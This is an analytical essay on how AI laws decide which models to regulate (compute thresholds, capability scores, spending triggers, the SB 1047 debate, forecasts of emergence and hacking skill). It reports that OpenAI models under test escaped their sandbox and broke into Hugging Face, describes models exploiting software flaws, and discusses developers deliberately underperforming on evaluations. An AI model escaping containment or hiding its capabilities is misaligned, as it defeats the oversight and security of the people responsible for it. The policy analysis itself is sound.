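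Narayanan and Kapoor add that developers have little incentive to do this testing thoroughly. A company that discovered its model could automate such an attack might have no way to prevent it, and would have to admit that it was knowingly releasing a tool for crime. They want outsiders with better incentives to lead the testing. Their proposal is close to the frontier-novelty rationale, because both call for someone independent to examine the most advanced models early. They do not propose a compute trigger, but outside testers need access to the models, and a legal duty could guarantee it.

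The July 2026 breach was one of the accidents for which they consider their argument weaker. OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of several models when the models escaped from an isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. No outside customer had misused the models. Even so, a defence outside the models worked. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion itself, days before OpenAI linked the intrusion to its tests, according to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*.

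### What a model adds to existing dangers

A criminal who uses a model might have done the same harm with a search engine. In February 2024 Kapoor, Bommasani and co-authors turned this thought into a test in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, which dealt with the dispute over whether companies should let the public download a model's weights. They ask about marginal risk, the harm a model adds to what people can already do with older models and other technology. For any hazard h, the idea amounts to a subtraction:

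marginal risk of h = expected harm from h with the model − expected harm from h without it

Both quantities account for the defences already in place. Suppose criminals send a million phishing emails a day and filters stop 99.9 percent of them, so 1,000 get through. A model then lets the criminals send two million a day. If the filters work as well as before, 2,000 get through, and the model has added 1,000. If all two million are also better written and get past the filters twice as often, 4,000 get through, and the model has added 3,000. Counting only the extra emails sent would put the increase at a million.

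As Narayanan and Kapoor summarise the results, openly available models added little risk in the automated search for software flaws but substantial risk in the production of sexual images of people without their consent. The test can therefore provide grounds for regulation as well as against it.

The answer also depends on which part of the hazard an analyst measures. OpenAI studied whether its models helped people find information about biological threats, using people who had only the internet as a baseline. Narayanan and Kapoor praise the study for including this baseline, which earlier studies lacked. But they argue that information is not the main obstacle, and the study did not examine whether a model helps someone obtain a laboratory or chemicals.

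Nobody can estimate the marginal risk of an unknown hazard. An analyst has to know which other tools people would use and which defences would stop them to estimate harm without the model, and what to count to estimate harm with it. Both estimates require identifying the hazard first, so Narayanan and Kapoor say that each type of misuse needs a separate comparison. Adding up the results gives the marginal risk of only the hazards someone has thought of. If a legislature required proof of marginal risk before imposing any duty, it would be treating the marginal risk of all other hazards as zero.

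Supporters of the marginal-risk test can answer that the alternative is worse, because a legislature that may act on a danger nobody can name or measure could justify a reporting form, a licence or a complete ban, and no evidence could prove it wrong. This objection is serious when defenders of the frontier-novelty rationale do not specify the duties a trigger should impose, but much weaker when they limit those duties to producing information. The marginal-risk test remains appropriate for restrictive duties, because a government that stops a company from releasing a model should be able to say what harm it expects to prevent.

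The test works for dangers that people have named but whose timing is uncertain, though evaluators have to repeat it as models improve. The low result for cybersecurity described models available in early 2024. According to KQED, the OpenAI models in the 2026 breach escaped by exploiting a previously unknown software flaw. To update the 2024 result, evaluators would need access to the newest models, preferably before release, and an information duty can provide that access.

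### The dispute over SB 1047

The argument about misdirected attention became prominent in August 2024, as California's SB 1047 neared its final votes. The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to test these models for the ability to cause catastrophic harm, take reasonable steps to reduce any danger they found, hire outside auditors every year, and be able to shut down any model still in their possession.

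Representative Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, wrote to the bill's sponsor, State Senator Scott Wiener, on 7 August. Lofgren (2024) described the science of AI safety as immature and said the bill depended on standards that did not yet exist. She also claimed, citing the marginal-risk paper, that there was little scientific evidence of mass casualties or harmful weapons from advanced models.

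Eight California Democrats in Congress sent a similar letter to Governor Newsom on 15 August. They were Lofgren, Anna Eshoo, Ro Khanna, Scott Peters, Tony Cárdenas, Ami Bera, Nanette Barragán and Lou Correa. Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California's AI bill* (2024) reported that they thought the bill was skewed toward extreme misuse and "hypothetical existential risks" and largely ignored already demonstrable risks, such as disinformation and non-consensual deepfakes.

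The reasoning behind the letter is that governments have limited time and expertise, so officials who examine models for imagined catastrophes can't spend that time on fraud or fake pornography, which already have victims. Hooker made a similar point a few weeks earlier, noting that governments were severely short of technical staff and that models already in use posed considerable risks.

Wiener (2024), in *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*, denied that California had to choose, because its legislature usually considers AI bills one at a time, whereas Congress often combines related proposals. He listed nine other pending bills, on subjects including deepfakes, deceptive election material and discrimination by automated systems. About 30 of the session's more than 50 AI bills were still proceeding. The Office of the Governor of California (2024) later announced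 that Newsom had signed 17 bills in the 30 days before his decision on SB 1047. This evidence does not support the claim that one bill on catastrophic risks crowded out the others. Lofgren's concern may apply better to a small agency whose few experts must enforce every AI law at once.

Wiener also rejected the word "hypothetical". He cited specialists who had tested advanced models and found them approaching a dangerous level of skill with biological weapons, and he noted that OpenAI and Anthropic had both identified such weapons as a potential threat from their models. He thus accepted Lofgren's demand for evidence and said the bill met it, which defends the hazard-proxy rationale. He came closer to defending action under uncertainty when he wrote that a legislature waiting for completely clear standards would never pass a law.

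Critics of regulating "hypothetical" risks still supported some ways of gathering information about them. In their letter of 19 August, Lofgren and Eshoo said there was too little evidence for "such a restrictive law", but they supported the bill's whistleblower protections and welcomed its public reporting requirements, which they thought would reveal more about advanced models and their "true risks". They objected mainly to the bill's restrictions and their likely effect on innovation, including on companies that publish their models for others to build on. SB 53 later kept reporting and whistleblower protection and dropped the shutdown and audit requirements.

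Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he warned that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could create a "false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might prove equally or more dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored how people used a model, and would apply strict standards to a large model's most basic functions regardless of whether it made critical decisions or handled sensitive data.

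These objections call for different changes. If small models are dangerous, the law needs additional rules to cover them, such as the lower threshold for biological models in President Biden's order. If large models often do harmless work, the law covers too much. A compute trigger that only required reports would weaken both objections, because it would not certify smaller models as safe and would burden developers of harmless large models less. A label such as the EU's "systemic risk" could still mislead the public.

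In *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, the writer Zvi attacked the preference for regulating uses. He argued that once a company has released a dangerous model, the government can prohibit some uses but cannot enforce those limits on users, let alone on the system itself. This argument is persuasive for criminals and anonymous users, but less so for banks and hospitals, which regulators already supervise and can inspect.

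Newsom wrote that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe" and called for proactive guardrails, as long as they were based on an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems and their capabilities. Such an analysis can show where capabilities are heading before anyone is hurt, so requiring one is a lower standard than requiring a demonstrated hazard. On the day of the veto, he named Fei-Fei Li, Tino Cuéllar and Jennifer Tour Chayes to help lead work on guardrails and ordered state agencies to expand their assessment of catastrophic risks. He later signed SB 53, so he evidently found a focus on large models acceptable once the duties were lighter.

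### Whether an unknown risk can justify a law

Some critics come close to ruling out unknown risks as a reason for legislation. After Newsom vetoed SB 1047, Lofgren said in the House Science Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto* (2024) that "any AI risk framework should be based on empirical data". NetChoice's *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024) said the bill's fundamental problem was that it "regulates model development instead of misuse". If only misuse justifies a rule, the government has no reason to examine a model during training.

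Lofgren allows an exception in her letter to Wiener. She approvingly cited a report in which the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a federal agency, advised the government to actively monitor models with publicly available weights for emerging risks rather than restrict them. Such monitoring begins before anyone has shown a hazard, so her disagreement with defenders of a compute trigger is partly about who should gather the information and whether the law should require developers to supply it.

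Other critics accept that unknown dangers are a reason to act but prefer to make society more resilient, so that a new danger does less damage whatever its source. Narayanan and Kapoor lean towards this view when they argue for defences outside the model. Their later essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, also fits it. The essay compares AI with electricity and the internet and rejects treating it as a separate and potentially superintelligent species. A reader who commented on their 2024 essay gave the example of better ventilation in buildings and better preparation for pandemics, which would be worth paying for because of existing viruses and would also help against a pathogen designed with AI.

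Resilience doesn't require anyone to predict which model will be dangerous, or how, but most general defences protect only against dangers similar to those people already know. Ventilation, for example, helps against an airborne virus from any source but not against a new way to attack the banking system. Early reports from developers could show which defences to build first, so the two approaches can support each other.

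Defences against misuse and compute triggers also place burdens on different people. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that defences against misuse place a great burden on the rest of society. For example, because AI can generate realistic pictures and video, everyone now has to find other ways to check whether an image is authentic. They believe developers have a moral duty to bear some of this burden but see no legal way to make them. A compute trigger places a burden directly on developers, but only for testing and reporting.

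Bruce Schneier applied the idea of resilience to cybersecurity in *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle* (2026), written shortly after the July 2026 breach. He urged the US government to make clear that it would not ban models with advanced hacking skills. He feared that if American companies had to weaken their models, defenders of computer systems would turn to Chinese and other models. This is a strong objection to restrictive duties, because the same skills help attackers and defenders, but it does not count against a duty to tell the government what a model can do.

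### The critics after the breach of July 2026

Few of the critics publicly changed their minds after the breach. Mission Local, a San Francisco news outlet, asked the members of Congress who had signed the August 2024 letter whether they still stood by it, and most declined to comment or did not reply. Lofgren and Khanna said they did not regret opposing SB 1047. Khanna said the federal government was better placed to regulate AI and called for an AI Safety Institute that would regulate reinforcement learning, which he blamed for the incident. Newsom's office pointed to SB 53 and said the state had designed it to be updated as threats changed, although state officials had found that the law did not require the breach to be reported.

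Wiener said "the critics were wrong" to dismiss his warnings as science fiction. Events have supported him on autonomous cyberattacks. But people had named that danger long before 2026, and his 2024 letter to Lofgren listed large cyberattacks among the risks the bill addressed. The breach therefore gives stronger support to rules about hacking than to a search for dangers nobody has imagined. Someone who insists on demonstrated hazards can now support rules about hacking without changing principle, and Khanna's proposal to regulate the training method he holds responsible is an example. But under that principle, the first incident happens before the rule exists, which is easier to accept for a break-in at one company than for an epidemic.

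Klonick (2026), in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out*, argued that self-serving hype about AI going rogue was steering regulators toward the wrong fixes. In September, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, described their position as a middle ground between the cybersecurity and AI safety communities. They said the safety community largely saw loss-of-control incidents as a crisis of alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend.

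## The case for keeping the aim and replacing the compute line

Some critics want governments to examine the most advanced models before anyone has shown a hazard, but doubt that training compute is the right way to identify those models. Dean Ball, a policy analyst who now works at OpenAI, had been sceptical of compute triggers since they entered the debate. Yet he called President Biden's threshold a plausible first draft in *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, an autumn 2024 essay in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional. He thought its basic purpose was to make OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta talk to the federal government about their development and safety plans. He wrote that compute thresholds are fine for that "contingent and transitory need", but expected them to fail in any law that had to last or that imposed real costs on developers.

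Ball's main objection is a dilemma. Compute keeps getting cheaper, so a fixed threshold covers more companies every year, including startups. If the government raises the threshold to spare them, it misses capable small models, because developers also learn to do more with less compute. He points out that 18 months after GPT-4's release, models with 8 billion parameters matched it on key benchmarks. He puts GPT-4 at 1.8 trillion parameters.

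The second half of this dilemma is a problem for a threshold meant to track a known hazard. It matters less for the frontier-novelty rationale, because a small model that catches up with GPT-4 a year and a half later does nothing new. A more serious worry is that new abilities may come from something other than a larger training run. Ball thought this was happening with OpenAI's o1, a model trained to reason before it answers.

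Ball and Ramakrishnan proposed an alternative in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (July 2025). They share much of the frontier-novelty rationale's aim. They think regulation's main task for now is to help the public and policymakers understand the risks of the most advanced AI, preferably before clearly dangerous properties emerge. But they doubt that legislators can define training compute well enough for this. They ask whether repeated work counts twice when a run fails and restarts from a saved copy, and whether all the compute used to run a model counts as training if the model keeps learning after release. A large model might also discover a better design, which its developer then uses to train a second model below the threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan think such questions have answers, but that states could answer them differently and companies could exploit the gaps.

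### Measuring capability directly

Capability is the obvious replacement for compute, and the EU already allows it as a trigger. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, technical evaluations alone can bring a model under the rules for systemic risk. The Commission can designate models below the compute threshold on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel.

For these designations, Annex XIII of the EU AI Act lists seven criteria:

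- the number of parameters;
- the quality or size of the training data;
- training compute, or a combination of estimates such as training cost, time and energy use;
- the kinds of input and output the model handles, such as text, images or biological sequences;
- results on benchmarks and evaluations, including the model's autonomy and the tools it can use;
- its reach in the EU market, which the Commission presumes to be high once at least 10,000 registered business users have access;
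- the number of registered end-users.

The developer knows the first four criteria before or during training, but not the other three. For the models behind AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, the European Commission advises that autonomy or tool use can be decisive. The two criteria about users serve a different purpose. *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, links reach to risks such as bias, which become relevant when many people use a model. Those risks need not involve any new ability.

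Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, the compute threshold makes the developer, rather than the Commission, responsible for flagging a model and arguing its status. The developer has to notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the capability condition or learning that its model will meet it, and must prove any claim that the model should be exempt. Below the threshold, the Commission must notice the model itself and make the case for designation. The developer can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons.

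The Act leaves open how to measure high-impact capabilities. Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren (2025), in *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models*, designed a method for the Joint Research Centre. They collected the scores of more than 30 models on public benchmarks and applied principal component analysis, a statistical technique that finds the weighted combination of scores along which the models differ most. They interpret this combination as general capability. With four benchmarks, covering general knowledge (K), graduate-level science (S), mathematics (M) and coding (C), the formula is:

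score = 2.60K + 3.27S + 2.30M + 1.98C − 5.25

The regulator then chooses a reference model, and any model that scores at least as high has high-impact capabilities. Hobbhahn and colleagues illustrated this with OpenAI's GPT-4o, whose score set the threshold at 0.99. Suppose a new model gets 70 percent of the knowledge questions right, 50 percent of the science, 60 percent of the mathematics and 90 percent of the coding. Its score is 1.82 + 1.64 + 1.38 + 1.78 − 5.25 = 1.37, which is above 0.99, so the rule covers it.

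Hobbhahn and colleagues propose testing in stages to keep costs down. In their example, a model that scores below 65 percent on general knowledge needs no further tests. Either the developer or the regulator could run the benchmarks, following a fixed procedure. They recommend updating the benchmarks and the threshold every six months, because leading models soon reach the top scores on any benchmark. They thought the coding benchmark in their formula might already have stopped separating the best models by May 2025.

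A developer could also make its model perform badly on purpose. Hobbhahn and colleagues would prohibit training on the test questions and use the regulator's result if the regulator gets a substantially better score with the same method. They also expect reputation to help, since customers see a low score as a sign of a poor product.

That commercial incentive is much weaker for tests of dangerous abilities. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that if a law applied only to models with dangerous properties, developers would have a reason not to look for them. Legislators would also have to define those properties in advance, while researchers still disagree about what they are and how to measure them. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), a white paper on how governments could pause AI development, rejects dangerous-capability evaluations as the main trigger because they miss unknown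 failures, and proposes using them to adjust a compute threshold instead.

A score for general capability avoids part of this problem. Like compute, it ranks models without requiring a named hazard. It can also identify a small model that performs unusually well. But it can't be measured until there is a model to test. It also depends on a new model's important abilities showing up on benchmarks chosen for older ones. Hobbhahn and colleagues note that coding tests, for example, would not effectively measure biological capabilities.

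American proposals for capability-based definitions are less detailed. In his May 2026 memo for the think tank Third Way, Sexton calls training compute a workable proxy but wants a definition that is "dynamic and, ideally, capability-based". He notes that California and New York have no explicit equivalent of the EU's power to designate individual models, and he would give the federal government that power. The government could take advice from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal body that tests models. CAISI does its deeper checks with developers who volunteer, so it would probably need a legal right of access to assess an unreleased model if the developer objected.

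The Center for Data Innovation, another think tank, also wants Congress to have CAISI write a dynamic definition, but would tie it to capabilities relevant to the risks that frontier laws already address. Such a definition would suit the hazard-proxy rationale better than it would suit a search for dangers nobody has identified yet.

### Regulating the developer

Ball and Ramakrishnan would base the trigger on a developer's spending instead of classifying models. Their sample clause covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. Legislators could choose a different amount or count only spending on compute. The developer would take the figure from its accounts and budget, so the duties could begin before it had planned any particular model.

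They compare AI companies with banks. Regulators approve drugs one at a time because a drug stays the same after it leaves the factory, whereas a failure in a bank's procedures can suddenly make a safe financial product risky. Many risks at an AI company likewise come from its wider activities. A spy might steal a valuable training method, or the company might run hundreds of small models together as one system. A rule about individual large models could miss both.

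Covering the company also removes the need to decide when an updated model counts as a new one. A developer could report at regular intervals on any major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies found in its models, and separately before any decision likely to bring a large jump in capability. The proposal's main attraction for someone looking for unknown dangers is that the duty applies however a new capability arises, whether from a larger training run, a better algorithm or more computation when the model answers.

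Ball and Ramakrishnan discuss two objections. The first is that a company could split its spending among subsidiaries. They reply that courts and regulators already have ways to treat related companies as one, and that so few firms work at the frontier that an evasion would be conspicuous. The second is that dangerous abilities may spread to many smaller developers. They accept that their approach might then be inadequate by itself and admit they have no very good answer for models behind the frontier.

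Under the frontier-novelty rationale, a small company that reaches the frontier first is a bigger problem than one that catches up later. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) cautions against generic thresholds based on company size for this reason, citing DeepSeek, a small Chinese company that built highly influential models. Such thresholds can also cover huge companies from other industries that are only experimenting with AI. A threshold based on AI spending would leave those companies out, but it could still miss a small company that reaches the frontier first.

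Revenue is a poorer guide than spending, because a developer may have an advanced model long before it sells much. But deciding which spending to count is also difficult. The sample clause covers work on models with reasoning abilities comparable to a typical human's, so a company could argue that some of its projects aim lower. Accountants would then face disputes much like those over which operations count as training.

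### Moving the threshold with the frontier

A frontier-relative threshold keeps compute as the measure but changes the number automatically. Erben, Negele, Heim and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds – Key Considerations for the EU AI Act*, recommend using compute to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models. They think this is more realistic than tracking a fixed level of capability as algorithms improve. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) likewise says a threshold of 10^26 operations should rise so that it affects only a few systems. This may keep the number of regulated models manageable, according to *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (2026).

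There are several ways to define the moving threshold, and each can go wrong. Suppose the law covers every model trained with at least one-tenth of the compute of the largest run, which used 5 × 10^26 FLOP. The threshold would be 5 × 10^25 FLOP. If one company then trained a model with 5 × 10^27 FLOP, the threshold would rise to 5 × 10^26 FLOP, and the law would not cover a rival's new model at 4 × 10^26 FLOP, even though it was almost as large as the previous record. Covering the 15 models trained with the most compute would include the rival's model, but a developer could not be sure of its model's rank before training because that depends on everyone else's plans.

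Both versions require a regulator to know how much compute the leading developers use, which many of them keep secret. The regulator would need a confidential register of compute use and would have to announce the threshold early enough for developers to prepare. For example, a law could fix the threshold for a year at a time, but the threshold would then fall behind if the leading developers' compute use jumped suddenly.

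Regulators could also define the frontier by performance. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) counts models and systems as frontier if they are no more than a year behind the state of the art on a broad set of benchmarks. It also quotes the Frontier Model Forum's definition, a general-purpose model that outperforms every model that has been in wide use for at least 12 months. A developer can apply the Forum's definition without knowing its rivals' secrets, since the older models are already available for comparison. But the developer has to wait for test results, so the definition cannot trigger duties before training.

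A compute threshold that rises with the frontier addresses Ball's complaint that a fixed threshold covers more companies every year. But it does nothing about new abilities that come from better methods, and if those abilities appear in small models, raising the threshold makes them easier to miss.

### Combining several criteria

In the California Report, written for Governor Newsom's working group on frontier models, Bommasani and colleagues advise policymakers to choose a threshold that fits the rule's purpose. For example, a rule about misuse might depend on test results, while a rule about large-scale disruption might depend on how widely a model is used. They say policymakers should then consider when a quantity first becomes known, how hard it is to measure, and whether outsiders can check it.

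Bommasani and colleagues conclude that legislators should not use training compute alone. If they use it at all, it may work best as an easily applied initial filter to identify developers who may deserve closer attention. They consider thresholds based on risk evaluations and observed impact promising, but nobody has settled which evaluations are trustworthy, and developers who publish their models openly may not know who uses them. They also want legislators to provide a way to replace the measure, as well as to update the threshold.

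How a law combines its criteria matters as much as which ones it includes. Suppose a compute threshold and a spending threshold would each catch 80 percent of the models that first show a new danger, and that their misses are unrelated. A law that applied when either threshold was passed would catch 96 percent of those models, while a law that required both would catch 64 percent. The actual gap would be smaller because compute and spending both grow with a developer's size, so their misses would overlap. Still, requiring both makes sense mainly for sparing small firms, which is how California uses its revenue test. A law meant to find unknown dangers needs more than one way to cover a model, such as the EU's power to designate models below its threshold.

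Criteria can also apply one after another. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) suggests that thresholds based jointly on compute and evaluation results might work better than either alone. *Beyond Training* (2026) similarly regards compute as a useful first screen during training but not as a way to govern what happens afterwards. Any such sequence has the weakness that a model below the first threshold never reaches the tests.

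*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out SB 53, lists which companies to cover among the choices California still has to make.

### The reply from defenders of compute

Defenders of compute triggers accept many of these criticisms. The EU's AI Office has called training compute an "imperfect proxy" and looked for other measures it could assess "with relative ease", as Out-Law News reported. Erben and colleagues acknowledge that capability is now less closely linked to the compute used in the first stage of training. But they argue that compute is the best proxy available before deployment and that "other metrics score worse on the required dimensions". Their reasons, like those in Heim's earlier paper with Koessler, include that compute can be estimated early and that outsiders could verify it. Benchmark results come later, and people can dispute how hard the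 tester tried.

This reply is convincing on timing when the alternative is testing or counting users, but less so against a spending threshold, which can apply at least as early as a compute threshold. Compute is also not always easier to verify. Bommasani and colleagues point out that outsiders can repeat an evaluation, whereas checking training compute may require monitoring the developer's computers. Such monitoring is harder when a company owns its data centres and no independent cloud provider has records of the work.

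Defenders can also point out that several alternatives keep compute in some form. Compute is one of the EU's seven criteria, and Ball and Ramakrishnan consider a law that covers a whole company once it has trained a single model above 10^26 FLOP. They think this could be a sensible intermediate step, although it would keep some of the drawbacks of counting operations.

| Trigger | When it can first apply | Who measures it and how others can check | Can it reach a hazard nobody has named? |
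|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed compute threshold | Before training | The developer; cloud providers may be able to confirm | Yes, if large runs show new abilities first and the number keeps up |
| Frontier-relative compute threshold | Before training, once the regulator knows the largest run | The developer and a regulator with a confidential register | Yes, if large runs show new abilities first |
| General capability score | After training | The developer or regulator; others can repeat the tests | Yes, unless the new ability is of a kind the benchmarks miss |
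| Test for a specific danger | After training | The developer or outside evaluators; others need access to repeat it | No |
| Spending on AI research | Before the developer plans a particular model | The developer; auditors can check its accounts | Yes, whatever the training method, but only at large developers |
| Revenue | Once the developer has substantial sales | The developer; auditors can check its accounts | Only if the developer already earns enough |
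| Number of users | After release | The developer; difficult for openly published models | Only after the model is in wide use |
| EU designation under Annex XIII | Mostly after training | The Commission, with alerts from its scientific panel | Yes, if someone notices the model |
| Compute filter followed by tests | Before training for the filter, afterwards for the tests | The developer, then evaluators | Yes above the threshold, if the tests are open-ended |

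## Do new dangers appear first in the most advanced models, and without warning?

A trigger can be based on operations, spending or benchmark scores. Using any of these to search for unknown dangers assumes that new dangers appear first in the most advanced models and that nobody can foresee them well enough to write a suitable rule in advance. Either assumption could be true without the other. If new dangers appeared first in the most advanced models but on a predictable schedule, a legislature could write a rule for each before it arrived. If they appeared without warning in models of every size, a trigger that covered only the most advanced models would miss dangers in smaller ones.

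Some aspects of a model's performance are easier to predict than others. The easiest is the model's average prediction error, which follows scaling laws. Benchmark scores are harder to predict, and it is harder still to predict when a model will acquire a specific dangerous ability, such as writing a working attack on a web browser. Nobody can forecast behaviour that no one has thought to test. Most research on predictability concerns error and benchmark scores, so it bears only indirectly on the dangers regulators care about.

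### The dispute over sudden jumps

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. The paper plotted published results against training compute. On many tasks, models did no better than guessing until compute reached a certain level, and then improved sharply. GPT-3 began to add and subtract three-digit numbers at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, while Google's LaMDA needed about 10^23. On a test covering 57 subjects, models trained with about 10^22 FLOP or less scored at chance, but those trained with 3 to 5 × 10^23 FLOP did much better.

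One of their examples shows that experts can misread a model's failure. The Word in Context test asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3, trained with about 3 × 10^23 FLOP, failed it, and its developers suggested that the model's design or training objective might be the cause. Google later trained PaLM, a model of the same general design, with 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, and it scored above chance.

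In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued that many of these jumps come from the way researchers score the tests. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains, all-or-nothing measures such as exact match rise abruptly, while the probability a model gives to each correct token improves smoothly. *Brain in a Vat* (2023) compares the effect to plotting x^n instead of x. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and the test gives credit only if all ten are right. If the model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others, it passes with probability p^10:

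| Chance of getting each token right | Chance of passing |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 2.8% |
| 80% | 10.7% |
| 90% | 34.9% |
| 99% | 90.4% |

A researcher who tested only a few models could see scores near zero and then a leap, although the underlying skill had grown steadily.

Wei and colleagues had partly anticipated this. They found that prediction error on six of their tasks was already falling while the ordinary scores remained close to chance. But they doubted that scoring fully explained the jumps, because jumps also occurred on classification tasks, where the model does not have to produce a long answer. They also could not use the smoother measure to predict when a jump would come.

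Others have defended emergence more directly. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du et al., 2024) objects that a model can give the correct option a higher probability without getting better at telling it from the wrong ones. It concludes, in a passage quoted in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025), that abilities appear when a model's error reaches a tipping point, and that this tipping point remains even under continuous metrics. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval task that a model cannot solve without a minimum number of layers, however the task is scored. Some jumps may therefore be real, even if many are not.

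The 2023 argument weakens the claim that abilities appear abruptly. If the underlying progress is smooth, a developer who measures the right quantity may see an ability coming. But to forecast a dangerous ability, the developer must already have thought of it, built a test that gives partial credit, and worked out how much partial success is enough to cause harm. For many dangers, the all-or-nothing measure is also the one that matters, as when an attacker completes nine of the ten steps in a break-in and still fails to get in.

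### How far benchmark scores can be forecast

A year later Schaeffer and Koyejo co-wrote a less optimistic paper, *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024). It examined five families of models, with up to 13 billion parameters, on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks, and calculated for each question how closely a model's result tracked its training compute.

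The researchers first measured the probability a model gives to the correct answer out of everything it could write. On a benchmark of science questions, this probability correlated strongly with compute (above 0.75) for about 90 percent of the questions. When they compared the correct answer only with the other options listed, as a multiple-choice test does, that share fell to about 40 percent. Accuracy, which counts only whether the model chose the right option, correlated even less with compute. The pattern was similar on the other benchmarks.

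Multiple-choice scores are hard to forecast because a researcher has to predict the probabilities a model gives to the wrong options as well as the correct one. Suppose a small model gives the correct option a probability of 2 percent and the only other option 1 percent, so it answers correctly. A larger model gives the correct option 4 percent and the other option 5 percent, so it gets the question wrong even though the probability of the correct answer has doubled. Schaeffer and colleagues found that a continuous score that also depends on the wrong options did not solve this problem, so smoother scoring is not enough to make an ability predictable.

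Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, had more success with the easier question of what score the best models reach after post-training, given the compute used in pre-training. Using about 5,000 existing models and 2,000 newly tested ones, they drew a curve for each of six benchmarks so that 98 percent of models would fall on or below it. At 10^24 FLOP, for example, the curves give scores of 83 percent for following instructions, 54 percent for hard mathematics and 42 percent for graduate-level science.

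Zhang and colleagues fitted the curve to models from one period and checked it against models from the next three months. On four of the six benchmarks, the share of new models on or below the curve stayed within two percentage points of the intended 98 percent. This difference does not measure how far individual scores were from a forecast. The curves also remained a good upper limit on most benchmarks for models released up to March 2026. The main exception was mathematics, where new models kept exceeding the curve.

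These results make it harder to argue that benchmark performance is generally unpredictable, but none of the benchmarks tests for a dangerous ability. The three-month checks also covered only amounts of compute already in the earlier data, whereas a search for new dangers mostly concerns models beyond that range. Zhang and colleagues accept that a new training method or design could raise the curve. In their own estimates for mathematics, the attainable score for a model with 13 billion parameters rose from 3 percent at the earliest date in their data to 94 percent at the latest.

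### What forecasters expected of hacking

Of the named dangers, hacking offers the best chance to compare forecasts with events. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, rates hacking tasks by how long a human expert would need for them. It estimates the length of the longest tasks a model can complete 80 percent of the time, which was 16 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

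AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the institute estimated in November 2025 that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had shortened the estimated doubling time to 4.7 months. At the November rate, models would handle tasks 2.8 times as long after a year, and at the February rate almost six times as long. Two new models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, then did substantially better than either trend. AISI cannot say by how much, because its longest task takes an expert 12 hours and both models succeeded at nearly all of its long tasks. It also warns that its curve describes past results and does not predict future ones.

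Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and withheld it from general release, mainly because of its hacking skill. It gave access to organisations that maintain important software, for defensive use only. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the company's safety policy did not require this restriction.

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026) reported that Mythos Preview could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. A month earlier, Anthropic had written that its previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6, was far better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them. Opus 4.6 had turned flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks twice in several hundred attempts. When Anthropic repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, it produced 181.

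The improvement was narrower than that comparison suggests. The test left out some of Firefox's defences, including the sandbox that isolates web pages from the rest of the computer, and almost every successful attempt used the same two flaws. With those flaws removed, Mythos Preview still did better than the older models. Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview could exploit four distinct flaws, while Opus 4.6 could exploit only one, and that one unreliably.

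In AISI's independent test, the same advance looks gradual when measured by steps completed and sudden when measured by completed attacks. In AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, models attempted a 32-step takeover of a simulated company network, which the institute estimates would take a person 20 hours. Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average and Mythos Preview 22. Mythos Preview was also the first model to complete the whole attack, which it did in three of its ten attempts. The network had no active defenders, so AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-protected company.

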